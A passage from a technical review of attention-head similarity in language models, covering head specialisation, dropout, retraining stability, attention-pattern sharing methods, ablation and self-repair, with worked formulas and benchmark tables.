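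Real heads have more ways to differ than heads in the model, which has one layer, no residual stream and no separate value matrices. The symmetry also applies only to heads in the same layer. Peng and colleagues' three heads are in different layers, so swapping them would change what the language model computes. They still add to the same residual stream and are trained on the same final error, so training could lead them to attend to the same useful tokens, but neither theory covers heads in different layers.

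### Specialisation on real text

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) followed individual heads in a two-layer model trained on ordinary text and code. Their measure estimates how much small random changes to one head's weights alone typically raise the model's error. A low value means many changes have no effect, which suggests the head does something simple.

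The heads' values started out similar and then diverged. When the researchers clustered the curves by shape, the clusters matched the heads' final roles. For example, heads that attend to the previous token formed one cluster. Induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, formed another. Several heads that ended up with these roles had earlier helped predict common short sequences of tokens. This fits the idea that heads learn the same easy, useful things before they specialise.

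Averaged over all the training data, the model's two induction heads had nearly the same value at the end of training. On computer code, however, one had a clearly higher value. Removing that head mostly hurt predictions of repeated text with punctuation and special characters. The two heads had therefore specialised further, despite being of the same type. The measure is based on weights and errors, so it doesn't show how similar their attention patterns were.

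### Dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. It could make heads similar by pushing several of them to learn the same job, so that the model still works when some are switched off. Clark and colleagues suspected that dropout was one cause of the similarity between heads in BERT.

Bian and colleagues tested this by training BERT from scratch with dropout ratios from 0 to 0.9. They varied dropout inside the attention heads, in the layers that combine the heads' outputs (hidden dropout), or both. They then averaged the distances between all pairs of heads on 1,000 sentences.

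Similarity between heads, measured by distance correlation, rose almost steadily as dropout increased. Measured by Jensen-Shannon distance, it rose until the dropout ratio reached 0.2, fell, and then rose sharply at the highest ratios. Hidden dropout had a stronger effect than attention dropout on both measures.

These results don't support a simple link, because the two measures move in opposite directions over much of the range. The average Jensen-Shannon distance also stays between roughly 0.56 and 0.61 across the whole range, so by this measure, heads trained without dropout are nearly as similar as the rest. The rise at the highest dropout ratios may simply be because a model that loses most of its connections at every step may learn very little, and untrained heads look alike anyway.

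Current large models generally don't use dropout in pretraining, as Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) point out in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. These models see most of their data only once, so there is little overfitting for dropout to prevent. In the paper's tests, BERT and Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters did better without it. Dropout may have added to the similarity between heads in older models, but it can't be the general cause.

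### Training the same model again

If the data and architecture determine which groups form, training the same model again from new random weights should produce the same groups. Bali and colleagues tested this most extensively, using 26 designs of GPT-like models with 2 to 12 layers and 7 to 124 million parameters. They trained 5 copies of each 12-layer design and 50 copies of each smaller one. They then compared heads on 100 prompts and defined a head's stability as its average similarity to the closest matching head in the same layer of each of the other copies.

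In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Middle-layer heads were also the most distinct from other heads in their own layer.

These two findings are closely connected. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern in every copy, each head has eight good matches in each of the other copies. A head with a distinctive pattern has at most one.

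High stability doesn't show that the groups are the same, either. Suppose that in one copy, six heads attend to the first token and two to the previous token, while in another copy, two attend to the first token and six to the previous token. Every head has a perfect match in the other copy, but the groups have different sizes.

The choice of optimiser also affects how stable heads are. Bali and colleagues trained matching copies with AdamW, which includes weight decay (it shrinks the weights slightly at every step). This made heads considerably more stable in the deeper models but hardly changed the quality of predictions. Many different sets of heads therefore seem to work about equally well, and details of training influence which set a model ends up with.

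They also found that the residual stream is more stable than the heads. This is plausible, since different head outputs can add up to the same total. But they used different measures for the stream and for attention, so the size of the gap means little.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared nine training runs for each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In all of them, heads that attend to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens of text. Their location in the model varied much more. A previous-token head is evidently so useful that every run produces one at about the same time, but chance has a large influence on which head becomes one.

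### Other sizes and other families

*IAM* (Zhao, Li and Zhao, 2025) compared attention patterns between models of different sizes. It matched heads in Qwen2-72B to the most similar patterns in Qwen2-7B on the same text, and the average cosine similarity was 0.954. When the matches came from Llama 3.2-1B instead, the average was only 0.568.

The researchers suggest that the high similarity within the Qwen2 family could come from a shared architecture, the same training texts, and simple, repetitive patterns in the larger model. They also mention that developers train some small models to imitate larger ones. These explanations are reasonable, but the two scores don't isolate the effect of family, because the Llama model is much smaller than Qwen2-7B and splits text into different tokens, so the researchers had to align the two sequences before comparing them. Comparing Qwen2-72B with a Qwen2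 model of about 1 billion parameters would at least separate size from family.

The matches are also very unevenly distributed. One head in the even smaller Qwen2-0.5B was the usual best match for more than 1,200 of the 5,120 heads in Qwen2-72B. This could mean that nearly a quarter of the large model's heads resemble one another. If two heads each have a cosine similarity of 0.954 with the same third pattern, their similarity with each other is at least $2\times0.954^2-1$, or 0.82. The paper doesn't report how close these matches are or what the shared pattern looks like, but an attention sink is an obvious candidate.

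Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, found similar types of heads in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. The models had to continue sequences such as AAABAAA. In each model, the researchers took the 20 heads whose outputs best matched human brain recordings from the same task, and grouped them by where they attended. A group that favoured the odd one out, such as the B, was among the three largest in all 17 models, and a group that favoured repeated items was among the three largest in 13.

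Groups that recur in so many models are hard to attribute to a single training run. However, the test is fairly easy to pass for the odd-one-out type, because on average about 47 per cent of a model's heads meet its threshold. Several of the 17 models are also further-trained versions of others, so they aren't independent cases.

Models may also have similar heads because developers derived some models from others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a few heads that matter for nearly every task in all the Llama models it tested and in two Qwen models. These heads are usually among the last in the first or second layer. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect separate training runs to produce the same positions.

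### What the text determines and what the training run determines

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) compares 67 models with up to 117 billion parameters, which helps to separate the influence of the text from that of the model. Its measure is each head's attention to a token, multiplied by the length of the vector the head writes from that token. Adding this up over all heads shows which tokens matter most to the model as a whole, while adding it up over all tokens shows how much each head contributes.

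The models ranked the tokens similarly. Each model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the others on the same document, but only 0.02 with the consensus on a different one. The division of work among heads differed much more between models. Within one model, the heads' shares of the work on one document had a correlation of 0.95 with their average shares on other documents. Heads in different models have no natural counterparts, so to compare models, the researchers averaged the shares over ten bands of layers. These averages had a correlation of 0.99 between two sets of documents in the same model, but only 0.37 between models with different architectures.

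This suggests one way heads could change together. If the text largely determines which tokens are useful for prediction, training will push many heads towards those tokens, and these heads will all shift when the text changes. Maiorca and colleagues also found that models with the same tokeniser agreed more about the tokens when their predictions were more alike, as we would expect if the prediction task is responsible. But these are totals over all heads, and very different groupings of heads can produce the same total.

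The data and architecture therefore seem to be the main influences on which types of heads form and roughly when they appear. The individual training run has more influence on which heads take on each role and on the details of the middle layers. The groups probably depend on both, because a common pull towards useful tokens causes them to form, while small initial differences affect which heads leave them.

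Nobody has compared whole similarity matrices between retrained copies of a model. The nine Pythia runs are public, so this would be fairly easy. A researcher could pair the heads of two copies one to one using one set of texts, then correlate the two similarity matrices on another set. They could also compare group sizes without pairing any heads. If the sizes matched but the paired matrices did not, the data and architecture would determine how many similar heads a model has, and chance would determine which ones.

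## Can one head's attention pattern stand in for another's?

If two heads are alike in a way that matters to the model, giving one the other's attention pattern should reduce accuracy only slightly. Several methods for speeding up models do this, so their results can serve as tests of similarity. Some methods copy all the attention weights, while others copy only a list of important tokens, and the receiving head computes its own weights for those tokens.

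### What a swap changes

Suppose a donor head gives five tokens the weights [0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02], and a recipient head gives them [0.20, 0.70, 0.05, 0.02, 0.03]. The two patterns overlap by 0.49, so if the recipient copies the donor's weights, its new pattern overlaps with its old one by only 0.49. If it uses only the donor's top two tokens and recomputes its own softmax over them, its weights become 0.22 and 0.78, and the overlap with its old pattern is 0.90.

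Using the donor's weights or list changes the head's output. Suppose one coordinate of the value vectors is 10 for the first token, −10 for the second and 0 for the rest. The recipient's normal output in that coordinate is −5. It becomes 5 with the donor's weights and −5.6 with the donor's list.

More generally, let $p_j$ be the recipient's weights and $m$ the share of its attention that falls on the list. Limiting the softmax to the list divides the weights on it by $m$ and sets all others to 0. The new weights $p'_j$ therefore satisfy

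$$\tfrac12\sum_j|p_j-p'_j| = 1-m$$

and the overlap between the old and new patterns is exactly $m$. Sharing a list only requires two heads to agree on which tokens matter. Sharing weights also requires them to agree on how much each token matters.

### Passing on the whole pattern

In *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared attention across the layers of four Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 100 texts from each of four tasks: common-sense questions, translation, working out which phrases refer to the same thing, and school mathematics. For each layer, they averaged the last token's attention over all heads, then computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the layers' averages.

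Neighbouring layers generally scored below 0.05 on every task. The attention sink doesn't seem to be the reason, because the scores stayed around 0.05 when the researchers left out the first token and rescaled the rest in a test on LLaMA3-8B with common-sense questions. The relations between layers also looked much the same across tasks. In LLaMA3-8B, for example, the first layer always differed from the others, and the fifth and sixth were always alike. An earlier version of the paper, *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models* (2024), calls this similarity "stable and input-agnostic".

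However, two layers can have the same average attention pattern without having similar heads. One layer could have two heads that each attend to a different token, and the next could have two heads that each split their attention evenly between those tokens. The averages would be identical, but each head would overlap by only 0.5 with any head in the other layer.

Mu and colleagues therefore also compared individual heads in LLaMA3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Heads with the same number in neighbouring layers had an average divergence of about 0.2, roughly the same as random pairs, as we would expect because heads are numbered arbitrarily. When each head was instead paired with the most similar head in the neighbouring layer, the divergence fell below 0.1 in most layers.

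A divergence of 0.1 is still not a very close match. It corresponds to a distance of 0.32, whereas Peng and colleagues let heads share a sparse pattern only when the distance is below 0.2. They compare blocks of tokens, however, which makes a small distance easier to reach. Picking the best of 32 candidates also improves the score by itself.

Mu and colleagues also found that the queries, keys and values of neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity near 0, while the products of queries and keys have a similarity near 1. They conclude that the layers attend alike but perform different functions. That may be true, but these measurements are weak evidence for it. Queries and keys could look unrelated because the heads are in a different order, or because of rotations that don't affect attention. The products could look alike because cosine similarity is affected by a constant added to every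 logit, which the softmax ignores. For example, the logits (−10, −8, −10) and (−8, −10, −10) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet one head puts 0.79 of its attention on the second token and the other puts 0.79 on the first.

Mu and colleagues changed 17 of the 32 layers in LLaMA3-8B so that each head reused the attention pattern of the same-numbered head in the layer before. The model kept 46.67 per cent of its original performance, averaged over 12 benchmarks. That figure overstates how much ability survived, because a model that guessed on the multiple-choice tests and scored zero on the rest would keep about 32 per cent. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 51.71 to 1.74 per cent.

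This result combines the effects of putting the heads in the wrong order and using some distant donors. Layers 17 to 31 all reused patterns in an unbroken run, so layer 31 effectively had layer 16's pattern.

To make sharing work, Mu and colleagues built LISA, which adds two small trained parts to each layer that reuses attention:

- An alignment network takes the 32 logits that the previous layer's heads gave to a pair of tokens and turns them into 32 new logits. With suitable weights it would simply reorder the heads, but it can also blend several of them. It is a feedforward network, separate from the ones the model already has.
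- A correction adds what the previous layer lacks. It comes from the current layer's own queries and keys, cut from 128 dimensions per head to 20.

The model kept 96.77 per cent of its performance with LISA in the same 17 layers. Using LISA in 27 layers reduced this to 88.38 per cent and lowered the model's GSM8K score to 31.77.

They also tested each part separately, using 21 layers and less training. The donor was one or two layers away for 14 of these layers and three to nine layers away for the other seven.

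| Version of LLaMA3-8B | PIQA (common sense) | CoQA (questions about a passage) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.69 | 67.40 | 51.71 |
| Direct reuse | 56.86 | 0.11 | 2.65 |
| With correction only | 52.99 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| With alignment only | 77.48 | 50.28 | 7.96 |
| With both | 80.09 | 63.03 | 26.84 |

Alignment alone recovers most of the lost performance on PIQA and CoQA, so the earlier layers' logits must contain much of the information about where the later layers attend. But the alignment network can combine all 32 heads, so this result doesn't show that one head can stand in for another. Math tasks seem to need details that the earlier layers don't supply.

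Whole attention patterns can be easier to share between heads in the same layer. CHAI shared patterns this way in LLaMA-7B with a loss of about one point of accuracy, but it had to regroup the heads for every prompt.

Models can also learn to share attention patterns. Mu and colleagues trained a small model from scratch with direct reuse in 8 of its 12 layers, and it did about as well as a normal one. However, the tests left little room for a large loss, because the normal model scored close to chance on several of them. On HellaSwag, where chance is 25 per cent, the normal model scored 28.95 and the sharing model 27.68.

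### Passing on a list of tokens

*Kascade* (Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that sharing full attention weights between layers lowered accuracy, but gives no figures. Its method instead shares lists of which tokens to attend to, each containing a tenth of the earlier tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 5 of the 32 layers choose the tokens, and the other 27 use their lists. In Qwen3-8B, 5 of the 36 layers choose.

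They compared two versions. In the first, each key-value group in a choosing layer makes its own list, and a fixed map assigns one of these lists to each group in the later layers. In the second, all heads share one list. They tested both on LongBench's long documents and on AIME-24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that take thousands of tokens of reasoning. For AIME-24, they replaced the Llama model with a version trained for reasoning.

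| Model | Test | Full attention | Separate lists | One common list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | LongBench | 45.92 | 45.02 | 45.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | LongBench | 46.35 | 44.57 | 45.02 |
| Llama, reasoning version | AIME-24 | 50.42 | 47.92 | 41.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME-24 | 73.75 | 70.42 | 65.83 |

On LongBench, the common list does slightly better than separate lists. On AIME-24, separate lists give 16 more correct answers out of 240 attempts in one model and 11 more in the other. The important tokens therefore seem to overlap enough between heads in the same layer for a common list to work on questions about documents, but not on long mathematical reasoning.

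*ProxyAttn* goes further and gives all 32 heads in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B the same ranking of blocks. The ranking comes from a proxy head, made by averaging the queries and keys of the heads it represents. Each real head then computes its own weights over the top-ranked blocks, using as many as it seems to need.

With 32 queries and 8 sets of keys, a proxy's logit is a crude average of 256 products, only 32 of which the model itself computes. The rest pair a head's query with keys from a different group. The resulting ranking is still useful, which is somewhat surprising and suggests that choosing blocks doesn't require a very accurate copy of any head's attention.

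HShare shares lists between heads, layers and successive generated tokens. In Wu and colleagues' mildest setting, a quarter of the heads in each layer reuse another head's list, an eighth of the layers reuse another layer's, and every second token reuses the previous token's. In the strongest setting, half of the heads in each layer, half of the layers and half of the tokens reuse lists.

| Method | Model | Heads using a shared choice | Test | Full attention | With sharing |
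|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProxyAttn* | Llama-3.1-8B | All, 1 proxy per layer | RULER | 89.46 | 90.18 |
| *ProxyAttn* | Qwen2.5-7B | All, 4 proxies per layer | RULER | 87.92 | 87.30 |
| *ProxyAttn* | Llama-3.1-70B | All, 1 proxy per layer | RULER | 65.03 | 62.23 |
| HShare | LLaMA3-70B | A quarter | GSM8K | 80.67 | 75.36 |
| HShare | LLaMA3-70B | Half | GSM8K | 80.67 | 74.15 |
| HShare | Mistral-7B | A quarter | GSM8K | 38.21 | 32.87 |
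| HShare | Mistral-7B | Half | GSM8K | 38.21 | 28.18 |

Some of these losses come from making heads ignore most tokens rather than from sharing. HShare keeps only 128 tokens in these tests. Without sharing lists, a similar method that keeps the same number of tokens scores 74.15 on LLaMA3-70B and 32.62 on Mistral-7B. HShare does noticeably worse than that only at its strongest setting on Mistral-7B.

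The same applies to *ProxyAttn*'s largest loss on a single task. When Llama-3.1-8B has to find the value for a given key in InfiniteBench, its score falls from 55.2 to 44.8. But *FlexPrefill* and *MInference 1.0*, which choose tokens or blocks separately for each head, score even lower, at 43.0 and 22.8.

### Lists in newer models

In some recent models, heads share a list of tokens by design. Each layer in DeepSeek Sparse Attention has a small extra module, the indexer, that picks 2,048 tokens, and all the layer's heads attend only to those. In *IndexCache*, Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that 70 to 100 per cent of the tokens picked in neighbouring layers of a 30-billion-parameter model are the same. They then removed the indexers from three quarters of the layers and had each of those layers use the list from the nearest earlier layer that still had an indexer.

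The result depended heavily on which indexers they kept. The average score on long-text benchmarks fell from 50.2 to 43.0 when the remaining indexers were evenly spaced, but only to 49.9 when a search chose them. In GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, the score fell from 78.4 to 72.7 with even spacing and to 78.0 with the search. A few layers evidently need tokens that the layers before them don't select. The search gave stable results with different sample texts, so which layers need their own indexers seems to depend on the model.

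Further training largely removes this dependence. When Bai and colleagues trained each remaining indexer to serve several layers, spacing the indexers evenly lowered the average score only from 51.0 to 50.6. Like Mu and colleagues' small model, this shows that layers can be trained to share, but not that their attention patterns already matched before that training.

Lists can differ quite a lot without much effect on attention. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that in its 69-billion-parameter model, the lists of neighbouring layers overlap only partly, yet one layer's list captures 93.2 per cent of the next layer's attention. By the formula above, if the next layer used that list, its pattern would overlap with its original by 0.93. The lists must differ mostly in tokens that get little weight.

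Some differences remain, however. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) selects tokens separately for each layer from a shared set of compressed keys. In DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, the resulting token lists captured up to 3.28 percentage points more of the heads' attention than the reused lists in *IndexCache*.

### How much a small loss proves

A swap can also succeed on a test because the recipient's pattern doesn't matter there, in which case the success is no evidence that the recipient resembles the donor. Mu and colleagues made LLaMA3-8B spread its attention evenly over all tokens in two neighbouring layers at a time, and in the deep layers this often did little harm. To keep 90 per cent of its performance, the model needed normal attention only in the shallow layers for the physical-commonsense test PIQA, in the first half of the layers for the general-knowledge test MMLU, and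 in most layers for the maths test GSM8K.

In *Kascade*, the lists from layer 14 of Llama serve all 17 later layers, including layers 18, 22 and 25, where Peng and colleagues found three similar heads in a closely related model. Deshmukh and colleagues deliberately gave deep layers less weight when choosing which layers produce the lists, because attention changes the residual stream less there, so this overlap does not necessarily confirm the similarity.

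All of these methods are designed for speed, so their developers look for swaps that do little damage. Mu and colleagues chose some of LISA's layers by how well the model still solved mathematics problems with swapped patterns. Bai and colleagues searched for the indexers whose removal hurt the model least. Small losses after such a search are therefore weak evidence that one head's pattern can replace another's in general.

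Benchmarks can also miss real changes. The evenly spaced version of *IndexCache* that lost 7.2 points on long texts lost only 0.8 on general knowledge and reasoning. With *Kascade*'s separate lists, the reasoning version of Llama solved nearly as many AIME problems as with full attention, but its solutions were 29 per cent longer.

The effect of swapping attention patterns is easier to interpret with a control that uses deliberately unsuitable ones. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaced attention patterns in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B with the outputs of short programs that imitate particular heads. Using a head's own program did less damage than removing the head's output, but using a program meant for a different type of head did more.

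The fixed map in *Kascade* provides a similar comparison between real heads. Deshmukh and colleagues made the map from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. On MuSiQue, matching heads by number did worse than using the map or a common list. In both models, the same map did better than the common list on AIME-24, a set of competition mathematics problems very different from the text used to make the map. If the relations between heads had changed completely, the map would have done no better than an arbitrary matching. This is fairly good evidence that heads which attend mostly to the same tokens on one kind of text also do so on another, although it comes from only 30 problems and Deshmukh and colleagues did not try an arbitrary matching on them.

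## Why does a model keep several heads that do similar work?

Heads with similar attention patterns may be duplicates, or they may do quite different things with the same tokens. A model may therefore need two heads even if one can use the other's pattern with little loss. Removing heads often suggests that the model doesn't need them all. In GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 heads, three heads supply most of the answer on a simple naming task, yet the model does almost as well without them. But two other heads attend to the same name and lower its score instead of raising it.

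### How researchers find out what a head does

Attention patterns are the easiest evidence to collect. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), for example, introduced a test for induction heads that uses a repeated sequence of random tokens. If the sequence contains A B and later A again, an induction head should attend from the second A to B and raise the score of B as the next token. Only the repetition makes B predictable, so a head that passes doesn't depend on meaning.

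A head's effect on the output shows what it does with the tokens it attends to. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final residual-stream vector by an output vector for that token. If a head adds the vector $h$ to the residual stream, it therefore favours "Mary" over "John" by

$$(w_{\text{Mary}}-w_{\text{John}})\cdot h$$

apart from a final rescaling. This is the head's direct effect, and it leaves out anything the head contributes through later layers.

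Ablation covers both routes. Researchers replace a head's output with zeros, with its average or with its output on an unrelated text, then measure how much worse the prediction becomes. The replacement determines what information is removed. For instance, an average over sentences with other names removes the specific name the head passes on but preserves the fact that it passes on a name. A narrower method, path patching, replaces the output only along a chosen route, such as the direct route from the head to the prediction.

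### One sentence in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On sentences of this type, the model prefers the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, and scores it 3.56 higher than the other name on average. Working backwards from the prediction, they found 26 heads of seven types:

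| Type of head | Attends from | Attends mainly to | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | where the first "John" is |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" |
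| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | the opposite of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | mostly names | little, unless the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) change the name movers' queries so that these heads attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary". With this change, the name movers give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59.

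Wang and colleagues tested whether name movers copy whatever name they attend to by passing the vectors of many names through each head's value-output weights. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The two negative name movers have similar attention patterns, but they pass the copying test only when the sign of their output is reversed, and then they pass it 98 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

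Heads with different attention patterns can also do similar work. The duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and the induction heads to "went", so their overlap could be close to 0, but both types seem to give later heads the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues patched both types together, replacing their outputs with those from sentences where the position signal was different. The model's preference for the right name fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not the positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect. Since they patched both types together, we can't tell how much each contributes.

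When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, now had the largest direct effects. Four of them closely resembled name movers before the removal. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two favoured "John".

### What removing a head can show

Suppose a model needs one unit of evidence for "Mary", and more than one unit makes no difference. Two heads could divide this work in at least four ways, all of them compatible with identical attention patterns:

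| Case | Units from each head | Lost without the first | Lost without the second | Lost without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second head is spare | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The heads are duplicates | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The second head is a backup | 1 and 0, but 0 and 1 without the first | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The heads share the work | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Ablation can't distinguish duplicate heads from backup heads, because the losses are the same in both cases. The two differ in what the second head contributes while the first is still working.

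Early work on pruning mostly concerned heads that a model could do without. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave each head in a translation model a gate that training could close, with a penalty for every open gate. Removing 38 of the 48 heads in the part of the model that reads the English sentence lowered its score on BLEU, a translation measure that runs from 0 to 100, by only 0.15 points. Heads with clear roles, such as tracking grammatical relations, were generally removed last. In the same year, Michel, Levy and Neubig found that removing individual heads often had little effect on a model's performance.

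These results don't show that the removed heads did nothing. The 38 removed heads may include one from each pair of duplicates. The remaining heads may also have adapted while the gates closed, and the same problem arises with Bian and colleagues' pruning of BERT.

Theory suggests that the number of spare heads depends on how much the model has to learn. In Sagitova and colleagues' model, a layer can lose all but about one head per hidden direction of the signal without serious harm. With eight heads and three directions, about five would be spare. Real text contains far more to learn, and *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that many small heads help by reducing interference between the relations the model must represent. A head that is spare on translation or on one benchmark may be necessary elsewhere. Similarly, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that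 different heads were inactive on different inputs.

### Self-repair

The compensation in GPT-2 small is an example of self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports self-repair in whole layers, where removing one attention layer increases another's effect on the output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's score minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

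Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better with a head removed.

Some self-repair occurs without any other head responding. Before making its prediction, the model divides the final vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so everything else counts for slightly more. If $L$ is the original score, $\Delta D$ the change in the head's direct effect and $S'$ the new divisor, the score changes by

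$$\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)L+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

For $L = 15$, $\Delta D = -0.5$ and $S/S' = 1.02$, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent difference in length makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they consider the figure rough.

Rescaling matters less for the backup name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name movers while keeping the divisors fixed, and the backups kept about 80 per cent of their added importance. They also measured how much each group of heads favours the right name when rescaling is allowed:

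| Source | Intact model | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The whole model also includes contributions from outside the heads.)

The backups' contribution rises by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.17, so the backups account for only about half of the compensation among heads. The other heads include the negative name movers, which have less to oppose once the name movers are gone, so much of the apparent backup is probably a drop in their opposition.

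Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that components which seem to switch on after an ablation were responding to the main signal all along. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of that signal: 1 in the intact model, 0 when it favours neither answer and −1 when it is reversed. They propose that a component contributes

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

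where own and $\gamma$ are constants. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component is a counterweight. One with own = 1.1 and $\gamma$ = −0.5 would contribute 0.6 in the intact model and 1.1 once the signal is neutral. It would look as if a backup had woken up, but the component would still be following the same rule.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a line to each component's contributions at three signal strengths, then used it to predict the contributions at two others. The median error was 9 per cent of the component's range. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. However, most of the components were smaller than a head, such as single neurons, and the researchers selected them because their weights relate to words about truth. The evidence for heads comes from GPT-2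 small, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect fit the rule, all as counterweights.

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant, but one of their experiments supports Ahmad and colleagues. They weakened the name movers in steps of 25 per cent and measured the further loss from removing a backup. As the name movers went from full strength to none, the average further loss rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. A backup that switched on at some threshold would have produced a jump, although averaging over eight heads could smooth out jumps at different points.

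The backups' attention patterns also suggest that they are partly active in the intact model. There, they already give the right name an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Ranking heads by this weight alone places a backup above another head 96 per cent of the time. This falls to 79 per cent among heads in the last three layers, where all the backups are, so part of the 96 per cent reflects a difference between late and early heads. Still, a similarity matrix could group many of the backups with the name movers even while the backups contribute little to the answer.

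### Why would training produce backups?

A model never loses a head in normal use, so *The Hydra Effect* describes it as surprising that a model would use parameters to replace one. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was responsible. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because large models are generally trained without it, and Rushing and Nanda found this kind of self-repair in models such as Llama-7B.

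Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that many heads improve a prediction step by step. In their account, an early part of the model writes a signal that a name is needed, and the first head that can respond supplies the name and marks the task as done. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head can respond to it. Consistent with this idea, the backup name movers sometimes move names on more general text, and they also start to do so when they receive the residual stream that the earlier name movers normally read.

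This would help explain why heads in different layers change together. They respond to the same signal in the residual stream, and when the text changes, that signal directs all of them to a different token. They could do this without being backups for each other.

The idea probably doesn't apply to every head. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that previous-token and induction heads are not repaired. Gong and colleagues found heads that matter more once a model's main induction heads are missing. But the score they used to measure this increase had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair each head carried out, across 12 tests on four kinds of heads. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, replacements for missing retrieval heads also did too little to preserve the answer.

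### One computation spread over several heads

Heads may also have similar patterns because none of them does a complete job alone. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes this as attention superposition, in which a model contains more basic attention operations than heads, so one operation can be spread over several heads and one head can take part in several operations. In a simple case of shared work, head F subtracted the unwanted part of head G's output.

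*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) provides some evidence from small models trained on two tasks. A model with four heads assigns a separate pair to each task, but when a model has only three, all of them work on both tasks. This superposition comes from having too few heads, whereas spare capacity means having more than the tasks need. Both conditions could occur in the same language model if some layers have fewer heads relative to their tasks than others.

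*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes heads that have the same attention patterns on average but can differ considerably on a single sequence. Each puts only about 0.8 of its attention on the correct token, and their effects on the output don't simply add up. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence of superposition. Averaged similarity matrices would show these heads as duplicates even if they complement each other on each text.

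Evidence from larger models depends on how researchers break attention down. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* trained a substitute for attention layers, made of many simpler units, and found that about 25 per cent of the units were spread across several of the original heads. But Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) say in *HeadVis* that they know of no confirmed case, in a real large language model, of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. A unit spread across several heads isn't enough to confirm such a case, because the substitute may divide up the computation differently from the model.

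### Do heads with the same job use the same dimensions?

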